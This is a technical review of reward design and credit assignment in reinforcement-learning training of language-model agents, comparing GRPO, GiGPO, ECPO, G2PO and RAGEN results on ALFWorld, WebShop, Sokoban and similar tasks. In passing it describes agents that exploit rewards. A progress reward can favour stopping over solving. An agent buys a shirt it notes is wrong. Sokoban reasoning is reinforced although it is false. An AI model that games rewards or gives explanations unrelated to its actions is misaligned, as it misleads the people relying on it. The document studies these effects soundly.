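The theorem assumes that the agent attempts one particular sub-task at each step. Some sub-tasks may depend on earlier ones, but once those are complete, each succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the rest. The theorem also assumes that each step's contribution to the update is independent of the other steps and has the same average relationship with success at every step. Under these assumptions, the ratio for a pass-or-fail reward scales as p^(n/2).

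Informally, a failed episode contributes nothing to the update, while a share pⁿ of episodes succeed and each contributes a push of roughly the same size, S. The average update is therefore pⁿS. Because successes are rare, the standard deviation is about √(pⁿ)S. The ratio of the average to the standard deviation is then about √(pⁿ), or p^(n/2).

With p = 0.9, the ratio is about 0.59 at 10 sub-tasks and 0.07 at 50. Raising it to 1 takes 1/pⁿ episodes, or about 3 for 10 sub-tasks and 194 for 50, which is also the average number of episodes per success. So for a pass-or-fail reward, the theorem is the problem of rare success in another form. Motwani and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a similar argument, but they square the ratio, so theirs scales as pⁿ.

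With the other rewards, the result depends on how the sub-tasks are connected:

| Reward | Independent sub-tasks | Each sub-task depends on all earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, at the end | p^(n/2) | p^(n/2) |
| Graded, at the end | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| For each sub-task, at its step | n^(1/2) | constant |

In this model, the number of episodes needed for a reliable update grows exponentially with n under a pass-or-fail score, because success is rare. A graded score reduces this to growth roughly in proportion to n. The remaining growth comes from delay, because the reward still arrives at the end and luck at each step affects the credit that all the other steps get. Rewarding each sub-task at its own step removes this noise, and the number of episodes no longer grows with n.

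The results for graded and step-level rewards need further conditions, which exclude tasks where many sub-tasks depend on one rare achievement. In such a task, even the ratio for step-level rewards can fall as n^(−1/2).

The calculation also leaves out the group average that GRPO subtracts from each score. This hardly matters for a pass-or-fail reward when success is rare, because the average is close to zero. For graded scores on independent sub-tasks, however, subtracting the expected score keeps the ratio constant as n grows. When each sub-task depends on the one before, the ratio still falls as n^(−1/2), because every step after the first failure adds noise but can't affect the score. The theorem therefore somewhat overstates the advantage of step-level rewards over GRPO with graded scores, though some advantage remains.

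### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Outside such simple tasks, someone has to decide what counts as progress. Fu and colleagues use a language model to extract a list of intermediate results, or "reasoning points", from a reference solution, with the final answer as the last. Software divides the agent's episode into segments, and each segment earns a reward of 1 for every new reasoning point it reaches, so the total reward is the number of reasoning points reached by the end.

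Simply counting the results an agent reaches could favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose the reference solution has three intermediate results and a final answer. An agent that finds all three but gets the answer wrong earns 3 points, while one that reaches the right answer by another route earns only 1. Fu and colleagues therefore use a rule they call shortcutting, which treats a result as reached once the agent has reached everything that depends on it. Every intermediate result leads to the final answer, so an agent that gets the answer right receives all 4 points, whichever route it took.

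They prove that the best policies under this reward are the same as under a pass-or-fail reward, provided that some policy can reach the goal with certainty. Without that condition, the result can fail. Suppose an agent can either stop safely and always earn 3 points, or take a gamble that earns 4 points half the time and 1 point otherwise. The gamble averages 2.5 points, so stopping earns more progress reward on average, although it never solves the task. A tight token limit can create this situation by making it impossible to finish reliably.

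### Tests on puzzles

Two of the experiments follow the theorem closely. Multi-Countdown gives the model n separate number puzzles, one per step. In each puzzle, the model must reach a target using each of four numbers once, such as making 82 from 20, 32, 59 and 75 (59 − 20 − 32 + 75). With a pass-or-fail reward, it has to solve all n puzzles to earn anything. In Matrix Manipulation, the model applies one operation per step to a grid of numbers, such as a rotation or a reflection, and an error in one step makes the later results wrong too.

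Fu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the number puzzles and a 4-billion-parameter one on the matrices, with up to 512 tokens per step for both. Within each task, the GRPO runs differed only in the reward. On both tasks, the models learned faster with step-level rewards than with pass-or-fail rewards, and the gap widened as n increased. It widened more slowly for matrices, as the theorem predicts. On Multi-Countdown, step-level rewards also beat graded rewards given at the end of the episode. This comparison is the clearest test of delay because the graded rewards already give credit for partial success.

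GSM-Infinite brings the comparison closer to ordinary reasoning. It generates word problems about connected quantities, with n as a measure of how many operations the solution takes. Fu and colleagues set 60% of the connections to be distractions. The smaller model wrote one answer of up to 4,096 tokens, which the software divided into four segments of equal length, and a Gemini model judged how many intermediate results each stage had reached. After 400 million training tokens, the success rates were:

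| Training reward | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Pass or fail | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Progress, scored once at the end | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Progress, scored by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |
| Logical correctness, scored by segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |

On the shortest problems, where the model often succeeded, a pass-or-fail reward worked slightly better than scoring progress by segment. At n = 16, the pass-or-fail reward barely improved the model. Giving partial credit raised success from 8.4% to 33.4%, and scoring by segment added another 8.1 points. At n = 24, the model learned when progress was scored by segment but hardly learned from a graded score at the end. The theorem does not obviously explain why the graded score failed there, and the researchers do not report the spread across repeated runs.

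Rewarding each segment for being logically correct made rewards more frequent, but it did worse than a pass-or-fail reward at every length. A model can write many correct statements that bring it no closer to the answer.

The gain at n = 24 also depended on two details of the method. Fu and colleagues added the ordinary reward for a correct answer to the progress reward, and success fell from 19.1% to 6.3% without this addition. They also omitted standard GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, and success fell to 7.1% when they restored it. As in the cold-potato example, the division may have made partial progress count as much as complete success.

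### Mathematics problems the model almost never solves

The researchers also collected 382 hard mathematics problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts of up to 8,192 tokens each. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens, at which it had no successes, and then tested it with a limit of 16,384 tokens, apparently on the same problems.

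Plain GRPO did not improve the success rate, which stayed at 0.4% with a single attempt and 2.3% with eight. Training with the progress reward raised these rates to 3.5% and 14.8%, though the model still failed on most of the problems. An existing method, which gives the model the opening of a reference solution during training, reached 1.2% and 6.3%. About 95% of the attempts provided a usable training signal under the progress reward, compared with about 0.2% under the pass-or-fail reward, so the model learned from attempts that GRPO could not use.

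Partial credit made much less difference on an easier collection, where success was less rare. The starting model solved 41.6% of the test problems in one attempt. Training with GRPO raised this to 44.1%, and training on progress raised it to 45.9%. On AIME 2025, the model trained with GRPO did better, scoring 56.0% against 53.5% for the model trained on progress.

These are all single-answer problems, so a lack of successes can stop training even when the model doesn't interact with an environment. Long agent tasks make a lack of successes more likely, but a hard enough mathematics problem can cause it too. An agent that already succeeds fairly often should gain less from partial credit.

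The remedy is harder to apply to agents. It needs a reference solution for every task, which Fu and colleagues obtained from stronger models, and a judge that can recognise the same progress in different words. It also assumes that progress is never lost. A proved lemma can still be used after a wrong turn, but an agent may find the right file and then delete it. A reward that counts only the points reached would still give the agent credit for finding the file. Fu and colleagues' step-level calculation has a related limitation, because it credits each step only for its own sub-task. Picking up a key would earn no credit for opening a door later, unless picking up the key was itself listed as a sub-task.

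## Household and shopping tasks: one score per episode or comparisons at each step

Feng and colleagues tried to work out credit for individual steps from the final score alone, without reference solutions like those of Fu and colleagues. They did this by comparing actions taken in the same situation in different episodes. They called the method group-in-group policy optimization (GiGPO) and tested it on household chores in ALFWorld and online shopping in WebShop.

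### Heating an egg and buying a shirt

ALFWorld has 4,639 tasks. Feng and colleagues print one full episode, in which a trained agent has to heat an egg and put it on a countertop. The agent opens the fridge and checks one countertop, finds no egg in either place, and then finds three on another countertop. It takes one to the microwave, opens the door, heats the egg, returns to the first countertop and puts the egg down. This takes ten of the 50 permitted steps.

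WebShop is a simulated online shop with more than 1.1 million products and about 12,000 written requests. The agent searches, clicks on results, chooses options such as colour and size, and buys something within 15 steps. In the printed example, the request is for a blue men's tuxedo shirt in size XXL for under $40. The agent searches and clicks the first result, a T-shirt with a printed pattern, although it notes in its written reasoning that this is not exactly the right item. It then picks the colour and size and buys the T-shirt.

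In WebShop, as in ALFWorld, the agent received 10 points for success, minus the small penalty for invalid actions. WebShop can also give partial credit for a purchase that meets some of the requirements. Feng and colleagues report that score, but they rewarded only complete success during training.

Success was rare enough at first to slow training, but not to stop it. The smaller of the two models, with 1.5 billion parameters, completed 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks before training. If all tasks had been equally hard, about 72% of groups of eight episodes would have contained no success. The agent could still learn something from those groups, because episodes with fewer invalid actions scored slightly higher and GRPO magnifies small differences when it divides by the standard deviation.

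### How GiGPO compares steps

In each of 150 iterations, the training software picks 16 tasks and runs eight episodes of each from the same starting point. It first computes the usual GRPO advantage, A_E, for each episode.

Next, the software looks for states that occur more than once, whether in different episodes or within one. Feng and colleagues call these anchor states. For the action taken at each visit, the software computes the discounted return, which counts later rewards for less:

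Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is 0.95, so a reward loses 5% of its value for each step of delay. The software then compares the returns from all visits to the same state, and adds the result to the episode's advantage:

A_S = (Rₜ − mean) / std

A = A_E + ωA_S

The weight ω was 1 in the experiments. Every token the agent writes at that step gets the combined advantage A. A second version of the method does not divide by the standard deviation in either part.

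Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a page of search results. In one episode, the agent clicks the second item, finds that it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. In another, it clicks "next page" and never finds a suitable product. If the purchase comes one step after the click on the first item, that click has a return of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The click on the second item came two steps earlier, so its return is 0.95³ × 10, or about 8.57. The click on "next page" has a return of 0. The three returns have a mean of 6.02 and a standard deviation of 4.28, which gives step advantages of +0.81 for the first item, +0.60 for the second and −1.41 for "next page".

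GRPO would have given both clicks in the successful episode the same advantage. GiGPO ranks the correct click higher, but only because of the discount, and the wrong click still gets +0.60 because the agent recovered from it. If the agent clicked the first item straight away and succeeded in most episodes of a full group, the mean return would be higher and the wrong click's return could fall below it.

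The step comparison removes the effect of luck before the agent reached the page, but not after, because the reward still arrives at the end. It also helps little when success is rare, because if all eight episodes fail, all the returns are zero apart from the small penalties. If all eight succeed, GRPO has almost nothing to learn from, while GiGPO can still favour faster routes because of the discount. Some of GiGPO's advantage over GRPO may come from this rather than from better credit for successes and failures.

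### Results on ALFWorld and WebShop

Feng and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and ran each method with three random seeds. The table shows average success rates and their spread across seeds.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 4.1% | 5.2% | 14.8% | 7.8% |
| PPO | 54.4 ± 3.1% | 51.5 ± 2.9% | 80.4 ± 2.7% | 68.7 ± 5.1% |
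| RLOO | 69.7 ± 2.5% | 52.1 ± 6.7% | 75.5 ± 4.6% | 65.7 ± 4.0% |
| GRPO | 72.8 ± 3.6% | 56.8 ± 3.8% | 77.6 ± 5.2% | 66.1 ± 3.7% |
| GiGPO | 86.7 ± 1.7% | 65.0 ± 3.2% | 90.8 ± 1.3% | 72.8 ± 3.2% |
| GiGPO, no division by std | 86.1 ± 4.7% | 67.4 ± 4.5% | 90.2 ± 2.3% | 75.2 ± 3.8% |

Finer credit assignment clearly improved results. On ALFWorld, GiGPO beat GRPO by 13.9 points with the small model and 13.2 with the larger one. On WebShop, the better version of GiGPO beat GRPO by 10.6 points with the small model and 9.1 with the larger one. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model that works from images scored 67.1% with GRPO and 81.0% with GiGPO.

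But GRPO achieved most of the improvement with one score per episode. It raised the small model's success rate on ALFWorld from 4.1% to 72.8%, which is 83% of the gain under GiGPO. In the other three columns, the share is between 83% and 87%. A single late score was therefore enough for an agent to learn most of these tasks. GiGPO still halved the small model's failure rate on ALFWorld, from 27% to 13%.

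PPO's results are mixed evidence for finer credit. Its critic can give each token its own advantage, yet with the small model PPO did much worse than GRPO on ALFWorld. With the larger model it did slightly better on both benchmarks, but the differences were within the spread of results. PPO also beats GRPO in text adventures. Finer credit helps only if it is accurate enough, and a critic has to learn to estimate it accurately during training.

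Feng and colleagues also tried DAPO's changes to GRPO on WebShop with the small model. These changes include resampling and allowing larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. They raised success from 56.8% to 66.1%, about as much as step-level credit did. Adding them to GiGPO gave 75.0%, so the two gains seem largely independent. An agent can evidently improve a great deal without any change in how training assigns credit within an episode.

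Removing either part of GiGPO's advantage made the small model worse. Performance fell on every task without the episode comparison, while removing the step comparison hurt most on harder tasks, such as cooling an object, placing two objects, and shopping. The step comparison provides no training signal for a state that occurs only once, so the signal there comes only from the episode's result.

Such states were a minority in ALFWorld. Throughout training, more than 65% of states occurred at least twice. Early on, over a fifth of the groups contained ten or more visits, because the agent repeated invalid actions or kept returning to the same states. By iteration 140, most groups had between six and eight visits, because the eight episodes had become similar.

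Finding the recurring states and comparing their returns took only 0.54 seconds of an iteration lasting about 363 seconds, or 0.15%. The paper's text gives a figure below 0.002%, apparently because it treats the fraction 0.0015 as a percentage.

Feng and colleagues found that an agent learns more on these tasks when credit is finer than one score per episode. They did not vary the number of steps before the reward. They also did not train the same models on single-answer tasks with a similar budget, so their results can't show how much harder agents are to train than mathematics models.

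### Rewarding a lucky action

A comparison at one state may rest on only a few episodes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* that this makes GiGPO unstable late in training. In their example, eight episodes pass through the same state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. One takes action B and also succeeds.

If we ignore the discount and count a success as 1, the mean return is 7/8. GiGPO then gives each success +0.38 and the one failure −2.65. B therefore gets +0.38, while the seven visits that chose A average −0.05. The update makes B more likely and A less likely, although the evidence for B is a single episode.

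The share of recurring states with such uneven evidence rose from 9% to 28% during training, as the agent settled into habits but still occasionally tried something else. Over the same period, GiGPO's reward began to oscillate.

The problem is mostly noise, though Li and colleagues call it a bias. If B had failed, GiGPO would have given it an advantage of −1.73. If B's true success rate is one half and A's results stay the same, B's advantage averages about −0.68, which correctly discourages B. Their proof that GiGPO over-rewards rare actions covers only the cases in which the rare action succeeds. Their test results are also consistent with noise that averages out, since GiGPO reached 71.9% on ALFWorld with four episodes per group, 87.5% with eight and 90.6% with ten.

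Their remedy, Evidence-Calibrated Policy Optimization (ECPO), first averages the returns of all visits that took the same action. It then pulls each average towards the mean for the state:

adjusted return = (n × action's average + κ × state's average) / (n + κ)

Here n is the number of visits that took the action, and κ is 2. The estimate falls from 1 to 0.92 for B, which has one visit, but barely changes for A, which has seven, rising from 0.857 to 0.861.

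ECPO also weights each state's comparison by the share of the variation in returns that the choice of action explains. The weight is low if episodes with the same action still ended very differently. In the example, the choice between A and B explains only about 2% of the variation, so the comparison should hardly count. ECPO also lowers the weight when a state has few visits.

With the small model, ECPO raised success from GiGPO's 87.5% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 64.6% to 71.9% on WebShop. The standard deviation of reward late in training fell from 0.746 to 0.555. Either half of the method alone brought ALFWorld success to just under 90%. The gains were smaller with the 7-billion-parameter model, from 90.8% to 91.9% on ALFWorld and from 72.4% to 74.7% on WebShop. With the small model, ECPO did worse than GiGPO on one type of chore, placing two objects, where success fell from 91.7% to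 81.7%.

It is less clear that the gains come from correcting lucky actions. After adjusting the estimates, ECPO divides them by their spread, which largely undoes the adjustment. By the published formulas, B's advantage becomes +1.34. The weight of 2% would make that negligible, but in the experiments Li and colleagues set a minimum weight of 0.5 for states that pass some basic checks. If this state passed them, B would get +0.67, more than GiGPO gave it. Other parts of ECPO might explain the improvement. It gives all visits with the same action the same step credit, and it ignores comparisons from the first few steps of an episode.

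Later methods use similar weights. *AdaStep* also scales each state's comparison by the share of variation in returns that the choice of action explains. *Back to the Definition* (2026) instead combines a task's episodes into a graph and uses the graph to estimate the value of each state and the advantage of each action.

### When matching text misleads

These comparisons assume that two visits to a state are alike. The egg episode shows how this assumption can fail. The agent visits the first countertop twice, and the environment returns the same text both times, listing an apple, a fork, two tomatoes and other items. On the first visit the agent has no egg and rightly moves on to the other countertop, but on the second it is holding a heated egg and puts it down.

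A method that matches states by this text would treat the two visits as one situation. Putting down the egg on the second visit completes the task, so it has a return of 10. Moving on from the first visit comes six steps earlier, so its return is about 7.35. If no other visits were in the group, putting down the egg would get a step advantage of +1 and moving on would get −1. But the agent could not have put down the egg on the first visit, because it had not found it yet. Similarly, the product page in the shirt episode reads the same before the agent has chosen a colour and size as when it clicks "buy now".

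*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) identifies a source of bias in step-level comparisons. Steps in the same group can follow different histories, so the model may have seen different prompts, whereas ordinary GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. The method therefore also forms smaller groups of steps that share more of their history, and combines the estimates from the larger and smaller groups. Comparisons within the smaller groups are fairer but draw on fewer episodes.

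Matching can also miss situations that are effectively the same. *PGPO* (2026), another method based on recurring states, notes that exact text matching works in environments with fixed templates but can fail when the wording or irrelevant details vary. ALFWorld and WebShop both use templates, which makes them favourable tests for GiGPO.

Comparing steps is harder in search tasks, because two agents rarely retrieve the same passages. *KnowGPO* (2026) found that even when steps with very similar search results were grouped together, 79.4% of the groups contained only one step, and only 51.8% of steps had another to be compared with. *KnowGPO* instead matches agents by the knowledge they have gathered so far, so it can compare many more steps.

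### Branching from the same point

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, create shared states on purpose. The agent first completes a few ordinary episodes. The software then picks random steps within them and has the agent continue from each in a new direction. The branches share the same history until they split, so the software doesn't need to search for matching states.

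Branching also saves computation, because the agent doesn't have to repeat the steps before the branch. In the standard setting, the agent completes two episodes for each question and adds two branches to each. A branch starts halfway through on average, so the four branches take about as much computation as two full episodes, and the agent gets six episodes for roughly the computation of four.

Each episode's advantage is the sum of two comparisons, one with the episodes in its own tree and one with those in all the trees. Ji and colleagues tested this on questions that an agent answers with a search engine. For questions that require combining several facts, a 3-billion-parameter model gave the following results:

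| Sampling and comparison | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Separate episodes, GRPO | 31.8% |
| Trees, compared across all trees | 33.8% |
| Trees, compared only within each tree | Training collapsed |
| Trees, both comparisons | 36.8% |

All four runs had about the same budget. The first two rows suggest that branching added 2 points even without finer credit. Comparing episodes within each tree added another 3 points, but only when combined with the wider comparison. With three episodes per tree, the average within a tree was too noisy to use alone. When each tree had seven episodes, comparison within trees worked on its own and reached 34.6%.

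Tree sampling helped most when there were few episodes. With a budget of two full episodes per question, separate sampling reached 14.9% and tree sampling 31.6%. With a budget of 16, the best tree setting led by only 3.4 points, 37.3% to 33.9%. This is expected if much of the difficulty is noise, which extra episodes also reduce.

When the software branched more finely, at arbitrary tokens in the middle of a step, the model answered only 22.2% of the questions correctly, well below plain GRPO. Ji and colleagues suggest that such branches waste computation and split the credit for what is really one decision.

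The agents in these tests made at most three searches, or five on the open web, so the results are little evidence of how agents would do in episodes of 50 steps. Branching was also easy with a search engine because the software only had to restore text.

### Building a graph from the episodes

*Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces G2PO, which keeps GiGPO's ordinary episodes but uses the recurring states differently. It joins all the episodes of a task into a graph, in which each distinct observation is a point and each action is a link from one point to the next.

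The value of a state, V, is the average discounted return from all visits to it. An action's credit then depends on how much it improves the agent's position:

δ = V(next state) − V(current state)

This is the prediction error of PPO's critic when the intermediate step has no reward, except that the values are averages over episodes instead of a second model's estimates. An action that leads to a promising state can still get credit when the agent then fails through bad luck, because other episodes succeeded from the same state.

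G2PO compares each δ with those of all the other actions in the task's episodes. GiGPO compares actions only within one state, so it can't distinguish a breakthrough from a small improvement at an unimportant point. In one example, an agent that has to cool a bowl mistakenly puts a cup in the microwave, then goes to the fridge, which it needs for the bowl. This move scores +0.55 when compared with other actions from the same state and +2.1 when compared across the whole graph. G2PO adds both scores to the usual episode advantage to get the final advantage.

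G2PO reached 95.0 ± 0.8% on ALFWorld and 71.2 ± 2.6% on WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 96.9% and 78.3% with the 7-billion-parameter model. The PPO and GRPO figures in these comparisons are identical to those of Feng and colleagues, including the spreads, so they are probably from the earlier runs.

Wang and colleagues also checked how well each kind of advantage identified useful actions in ALFWorld. They measured an action's importance by how often the agent succeeded after taking it. The correlation with importance was 0.03 for the episode advantage, 0.05 for the comparison within one state and 0.25 for the comparison across the graph. The measure is crude, since an action can precede success without helping to cause it, but the results suggest that the episode advantage used by GRPO carries little information about any single action. GRPO still reached 72.8% on the same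 benchmark, so a very weak signal, averaged over thousands of episodes, was enough for most of the learning.

G2PO's main experiments still match observations by their exact text. In a further ALFWorld test, the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences into every observation and merged observations that were at least 95% similar. The success rate stayed about the same, at 95.3%. This shows that the method can tolerate some irrelevant text, but the test did not change how often the underlying states recurred.

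In AppWorld, a harder test, an agent writes Python code to operate simulated apps, such as a music player and a payment service, for up to 30 steps. The average group contained only two visits to the same state, compared with about five in ALFWorld and WebShop. With a 14-billion-parameter model, GRPO completed 24.8% of the tasks, GiGPO 25.7% and G2PO 27.6%. GiGPO led GRPO by only 0.9 points, compared with 13.9 with the small model on ALFWorld. The scarcity of recurring states may not fully explain the smaller lead, because AppWorld is also harder in other ways and the model trained for only 50 iterations.

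## Small games in which training collapses

Agents trained with GRPO learned most of ALFWorld and WebShop from a single score per episode. But in *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on games with much shorter episodes and saw them improve for a while, then get worse, often permanently. They called this failure the Echo Trap and presented it as a problem that arises when developers apply single-answer methods to tasks with many steps. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of agents that search for information and write reports, repeats this view and adds that sparse pass-or-fail rewards cannot distinguish a lucky success from good reasoning.

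### Four games with short episodes

In Bandit, the agent chooses once between two options, Phoenix and Dragon, and gets its reward immediately. Phoenix always gives a reward of 0.15. Dragon gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.25. Dragon is therefore the right choice, even though Phoenix gives more in three games out of four.

In Sokoban, the agent pushes a box across a small grid to a target. It can't pull the box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The reward is −0.1 for each action, +1 for a box on the target, −1 for a box off the target, and +10 for solving the puzzle.

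In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and slides sideways otherwise. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for any other outcome. The fourth environment is WebShop, where the reward depends on what the agent buys.

Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the first three games and a 3-billion-parameter one on WebShop. In each training iteration, the agent played eight tasks 16 times each. The agent could list several actions in one step, so they limited each episode to five steps and ten actions. However, one WebShop episode they print has at least nine steps. Training lasted up to 200 iterations, or 100 for WebShop. The table combines their results with figures from an earlier version of *RAGEN*.

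| Game | When the reward comes | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | After the only step | Collapsed from about iteration 20 | Stable until about iteration 100 |
| Sokoban | After every action | Collapsed from about iteration 10 | Stable until about iteration 50 |
| Frozen Lake | On reaching the goal | More stable than PPO | Collapsed at about iteration 90 |
| WebShop | On buying something | Improved | Improved |

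Sokoban gives frequent rewards, but their frequency makes little difference to GRPO, which uses only their total. PPO can use their timing. In these runs λ was 1, so PPO passed the final reward back to earlier tokens without reducing it.

### Warning signs

At the start of training on Bandit, the model's responses interpreted the names of the two arms, Dragon and Phoenix, in varied ways. One response linked Dragon with patience and strength, and Phoenix with speed and creativity. By iteration 150, the responses were nearly identical to "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon."

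Wang and colleagues think that training amplifies shortcuts. A phrase that earned a reward becomes more common, so it fills more of the next batch and gets reinforced again. As the episodes of a task become alike, their scores stop differing. Eventually the updates become very large, after which the agent rarely recovers. *RAGEN* gives the following iterations for these signs, apparently all from PPO runs:

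| Game | Scores within groups | Average reward | Very large updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Variation drops at 40 | Collapses at 90 | 90 |
| Bandit | Variation lowest at about 70 | Peaks at about 120 | 170 |
| Sokoban | Variation collapses at about 10 | Collapses at about 10 | 110 |

Frozen Lake fits the description best, since variation in its scores fell 50 iterations before training collapsed. Variation can fall while the average stays the same. If an agent succeeds in a quarter of its episodes on every map, the scores in each group of episodes on the same map have a standard deviation of about 0.43. If it always succeeds on a quarter of the maps and always fails on the others, the average is still 0.25, but no group has any variation.

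On Sokoban, the fall in variation can't serve as an early warning of collapse, because reward falls at the same time. The timing is also hard to reconcile with the earlier version's statement that PPO was stable on Sokoban until iteration 50.

In Bandit, the low point in variation at iteration 70 probably means instead that the agent mostly chose Phoenix and had not yet learned that Dragon was better. Under the published rewards, 16 choices of Phoenix all score 0.15 and so have no variation, while 16 choices of Dragon have a standard deviation of about 0.43 because Dragon's reward is random. An agent stuck on phrases about Dragon would therefore show high variation.

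Training can also go wrong in Bandit, even though the reward is immediate. Once the agent always chooses Dragon, it has nothing left to learn, but GRPO keeps updating it. On average, the agent wins four of the 16 episodes by luck. The tokens in those episodes get an advantage of +1.73, while those in the other 12 get −0.58, so the update favours whatever wording the agent happened to use when it won.

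### Training only on tasks with mixed results

Wang and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by ranking the tasks in each iteration by the standard deviation of their scores and training only on those with the most variation. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the tasks delayed the collapse from iteration 100 to 140, and keeping 50% prevented it for the whole run. Filtering helped GRPO less.

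Tasks with uniform results are worth dropping because they can still change the model. Under GRPO their advantages are zero, but the update may contain other terms that don't depend on the reward, such as a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, or an entropy bonus, which encourages varied output. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), a paper on agents that operate phones, points out that when all scores in a group are equal, only the KL penalty remains in its GRPO update. PPO can still produce advantages for such groups because its critic rarely predicts the result exactly, but these advantages mostly reflect the critic's errors.

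But filtering also reduces the number of updates, which could explain the results equally well. The software updated the model once every 32 episodes, so an unfiltered iteration of 128 episodes gave four updates, and collapse at iteration 100 came after about 400 updates. If the software kept the same update size when it filtered, keeping 75% of the tasks gave three updates per iteration, and collapse at iteration 140 came after about 420. Keeping 50% gave two per iteration, or 400 over the full 200 iterations, so that run may have ended before it could collapse. A run that dropped tasks at random could have separated the two explanations, but Wang and colleagues do not report one.

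They also tried removing the KL penalty and allowing larger increases in a token's probability, two changes taken from DAPO. Each delayed PPO's collapse and raised its best success rate, although the rewards and their timing stayed the same.

### Reasoning that fades

In Sokoban, the average length of the agent's written reasoning fell from 307.1 tokens at the start to 104.6 at iteration 100 and 89.5 at iteration 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the sparse, delayed reward of multi-step tasks caused the decline, because it often can't distinguish coherent reasoning from successful trial and error.

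In one example, the agent solved a puzzle in three steps. At the second step, it wrote that it would push a box on its left, although the box was directly above it. It moved left twice and then up, which happened to bring it to the right place to push the box onto the target. The reward then reinforced the mistaken explanation along with the moves.

The researchers also trained agents to act without writing any reasoning. In Bandit, these agents chose correctly 81.3% of the time when tested on a new pair of names, compared with 100% for agents that reasoned. When the names suggested the wrong option, agents chose correctly 56.3% of the time without reasoning and 67.6% with it. In Sokoban, reasoning made almost no difference, with success rates of 20.7% without it and 21.5% with it. When the researchers changed the symbols on the grid, the agent without reasoning did better, at 26.2% against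 18.8%, a gap of about two standard errors on 256 test puzzles.

However, reasoning also shrank in Bandit, which has one step and an immediate reward, and this is evidence against delay as the cause. It fell from 66.0 to 17.6 tokens, or by 73%, compared with 71% in Sokoban. In the version of Bandit with misleading names, it fell by only 55%, from 68.8 to 30.7 tokens. How much the task requires reasoning seems to matter more than when the reward comes. Once an agent has learned to choose Dragon, it no longer needs to reason about the choice, and the reward gives it no incentive to do so.

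The Sokoban example doesn't depend on delay either. An immediate reward for a useful move would also have reinforced the wrong explanation, because the reward would depend only on the move. To fix that, a developer would have to score the reasoning itself.

### Whether late rewards caused the collapse

The timing of the reward doesn't explain the collapses. Bandit has no delay, yet training on it collapsed under both methods. Sokoban gives a reward after every action, and training on it collapsed soonest. WebShop may have the longest delay, but performance on it improved throughout.

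WebShop is a weak counterexample, though. Wang and colleagues attribute its stability to the model's knowledge of ordinary language and its high initial success rate. The model was also six times as large, and training stopped at iteration 100, earlier than Bandit under PPO reached its best reward.

No experiment in *RAGEN* changed only the timing of the reward. The closest experiment varied how many actions the agent could take in each step. In Sokoban, success rose from 12.1% with one action to 33.6% with six, then fell to 22.3% with seven. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to noise and diluted reward. But changing this limit also changes what the agent can do, since one action per step gives it only five moves to solve the puzzle. Even the longest game episodes are far shorter than the 50 steps of ALFWorld, so the experiments provide little evidence about delays of that length.

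In Sokoban, the same kind of model solved 74.6% of puzzles after training on 1,000 example solutions from a search algorithm, but only 20.3% after reinforcement learning. The model was therefore large enough to learn the game, which suggests that reinforcement learning did poorly because the model seldom found good solutions by itself. In Frozen Lake, the two methods scored similarly, at 23% and 21.8%, probably because random slips on the ice limit any agent.

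### What the same group found in 2026

A year later, in *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) traced much of the problem to groups in which scores hardly differ. They worked mainly with a 3-billion-parameter model and added single-answer arithmetic and programming tasks.

They describe a failure that the usual measure of variety, entropy, can miss. An agent may write different text each time it attempts a task, but draw on the same stock phrases for every task. For a task X and a piece of reasoning Z, information theory separates the two kinds of variety:

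H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Let X be the task and Z the model's reasoning. H(Z) measures the total variety of the reasoning, and H(Z | X) measures its variety within one task. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning reveals about the task. *RAGEN-2* introduces the term "template collapse" for a fall in mutual information while variety within each task stays high.

To estimate mutual information, the researchers compute how likely the model would be to write a given piece of reasoning for each task in the batch. Specific reasoning should be most likely for its own task, while stock phrases are about equally likely for every task. In unfiltered training, this measure fell before the success rate did. Across runs, one version of it correlated with success at +0.39, while measures based on entropy correlated at between −0.11 and −0.14.

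Their explanation is that when scores within a group hardly differ, the part of the update that depends on reward becomes small:

size of reward-based update ≤ C × √Var(R | X)

Here Var(R | X) is the variance of the scores for task X, and C depends on the model. The KL penalty and entropy bonus don't shrink when this variance does. They push the model in much the same way on every task, so they gradually erase what is specific to each task.

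Tasks are more useful for learning when their scores vary more. In the most direct test of this, the researchers ranked Sokoban tasks by the variance of their scores and trained four agents, each on a different quarter of the ranking. From the most varied quarter to the least, the agents reached 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. Each agent trained on the same number of tasks, so the number of updates can't explain the difference.

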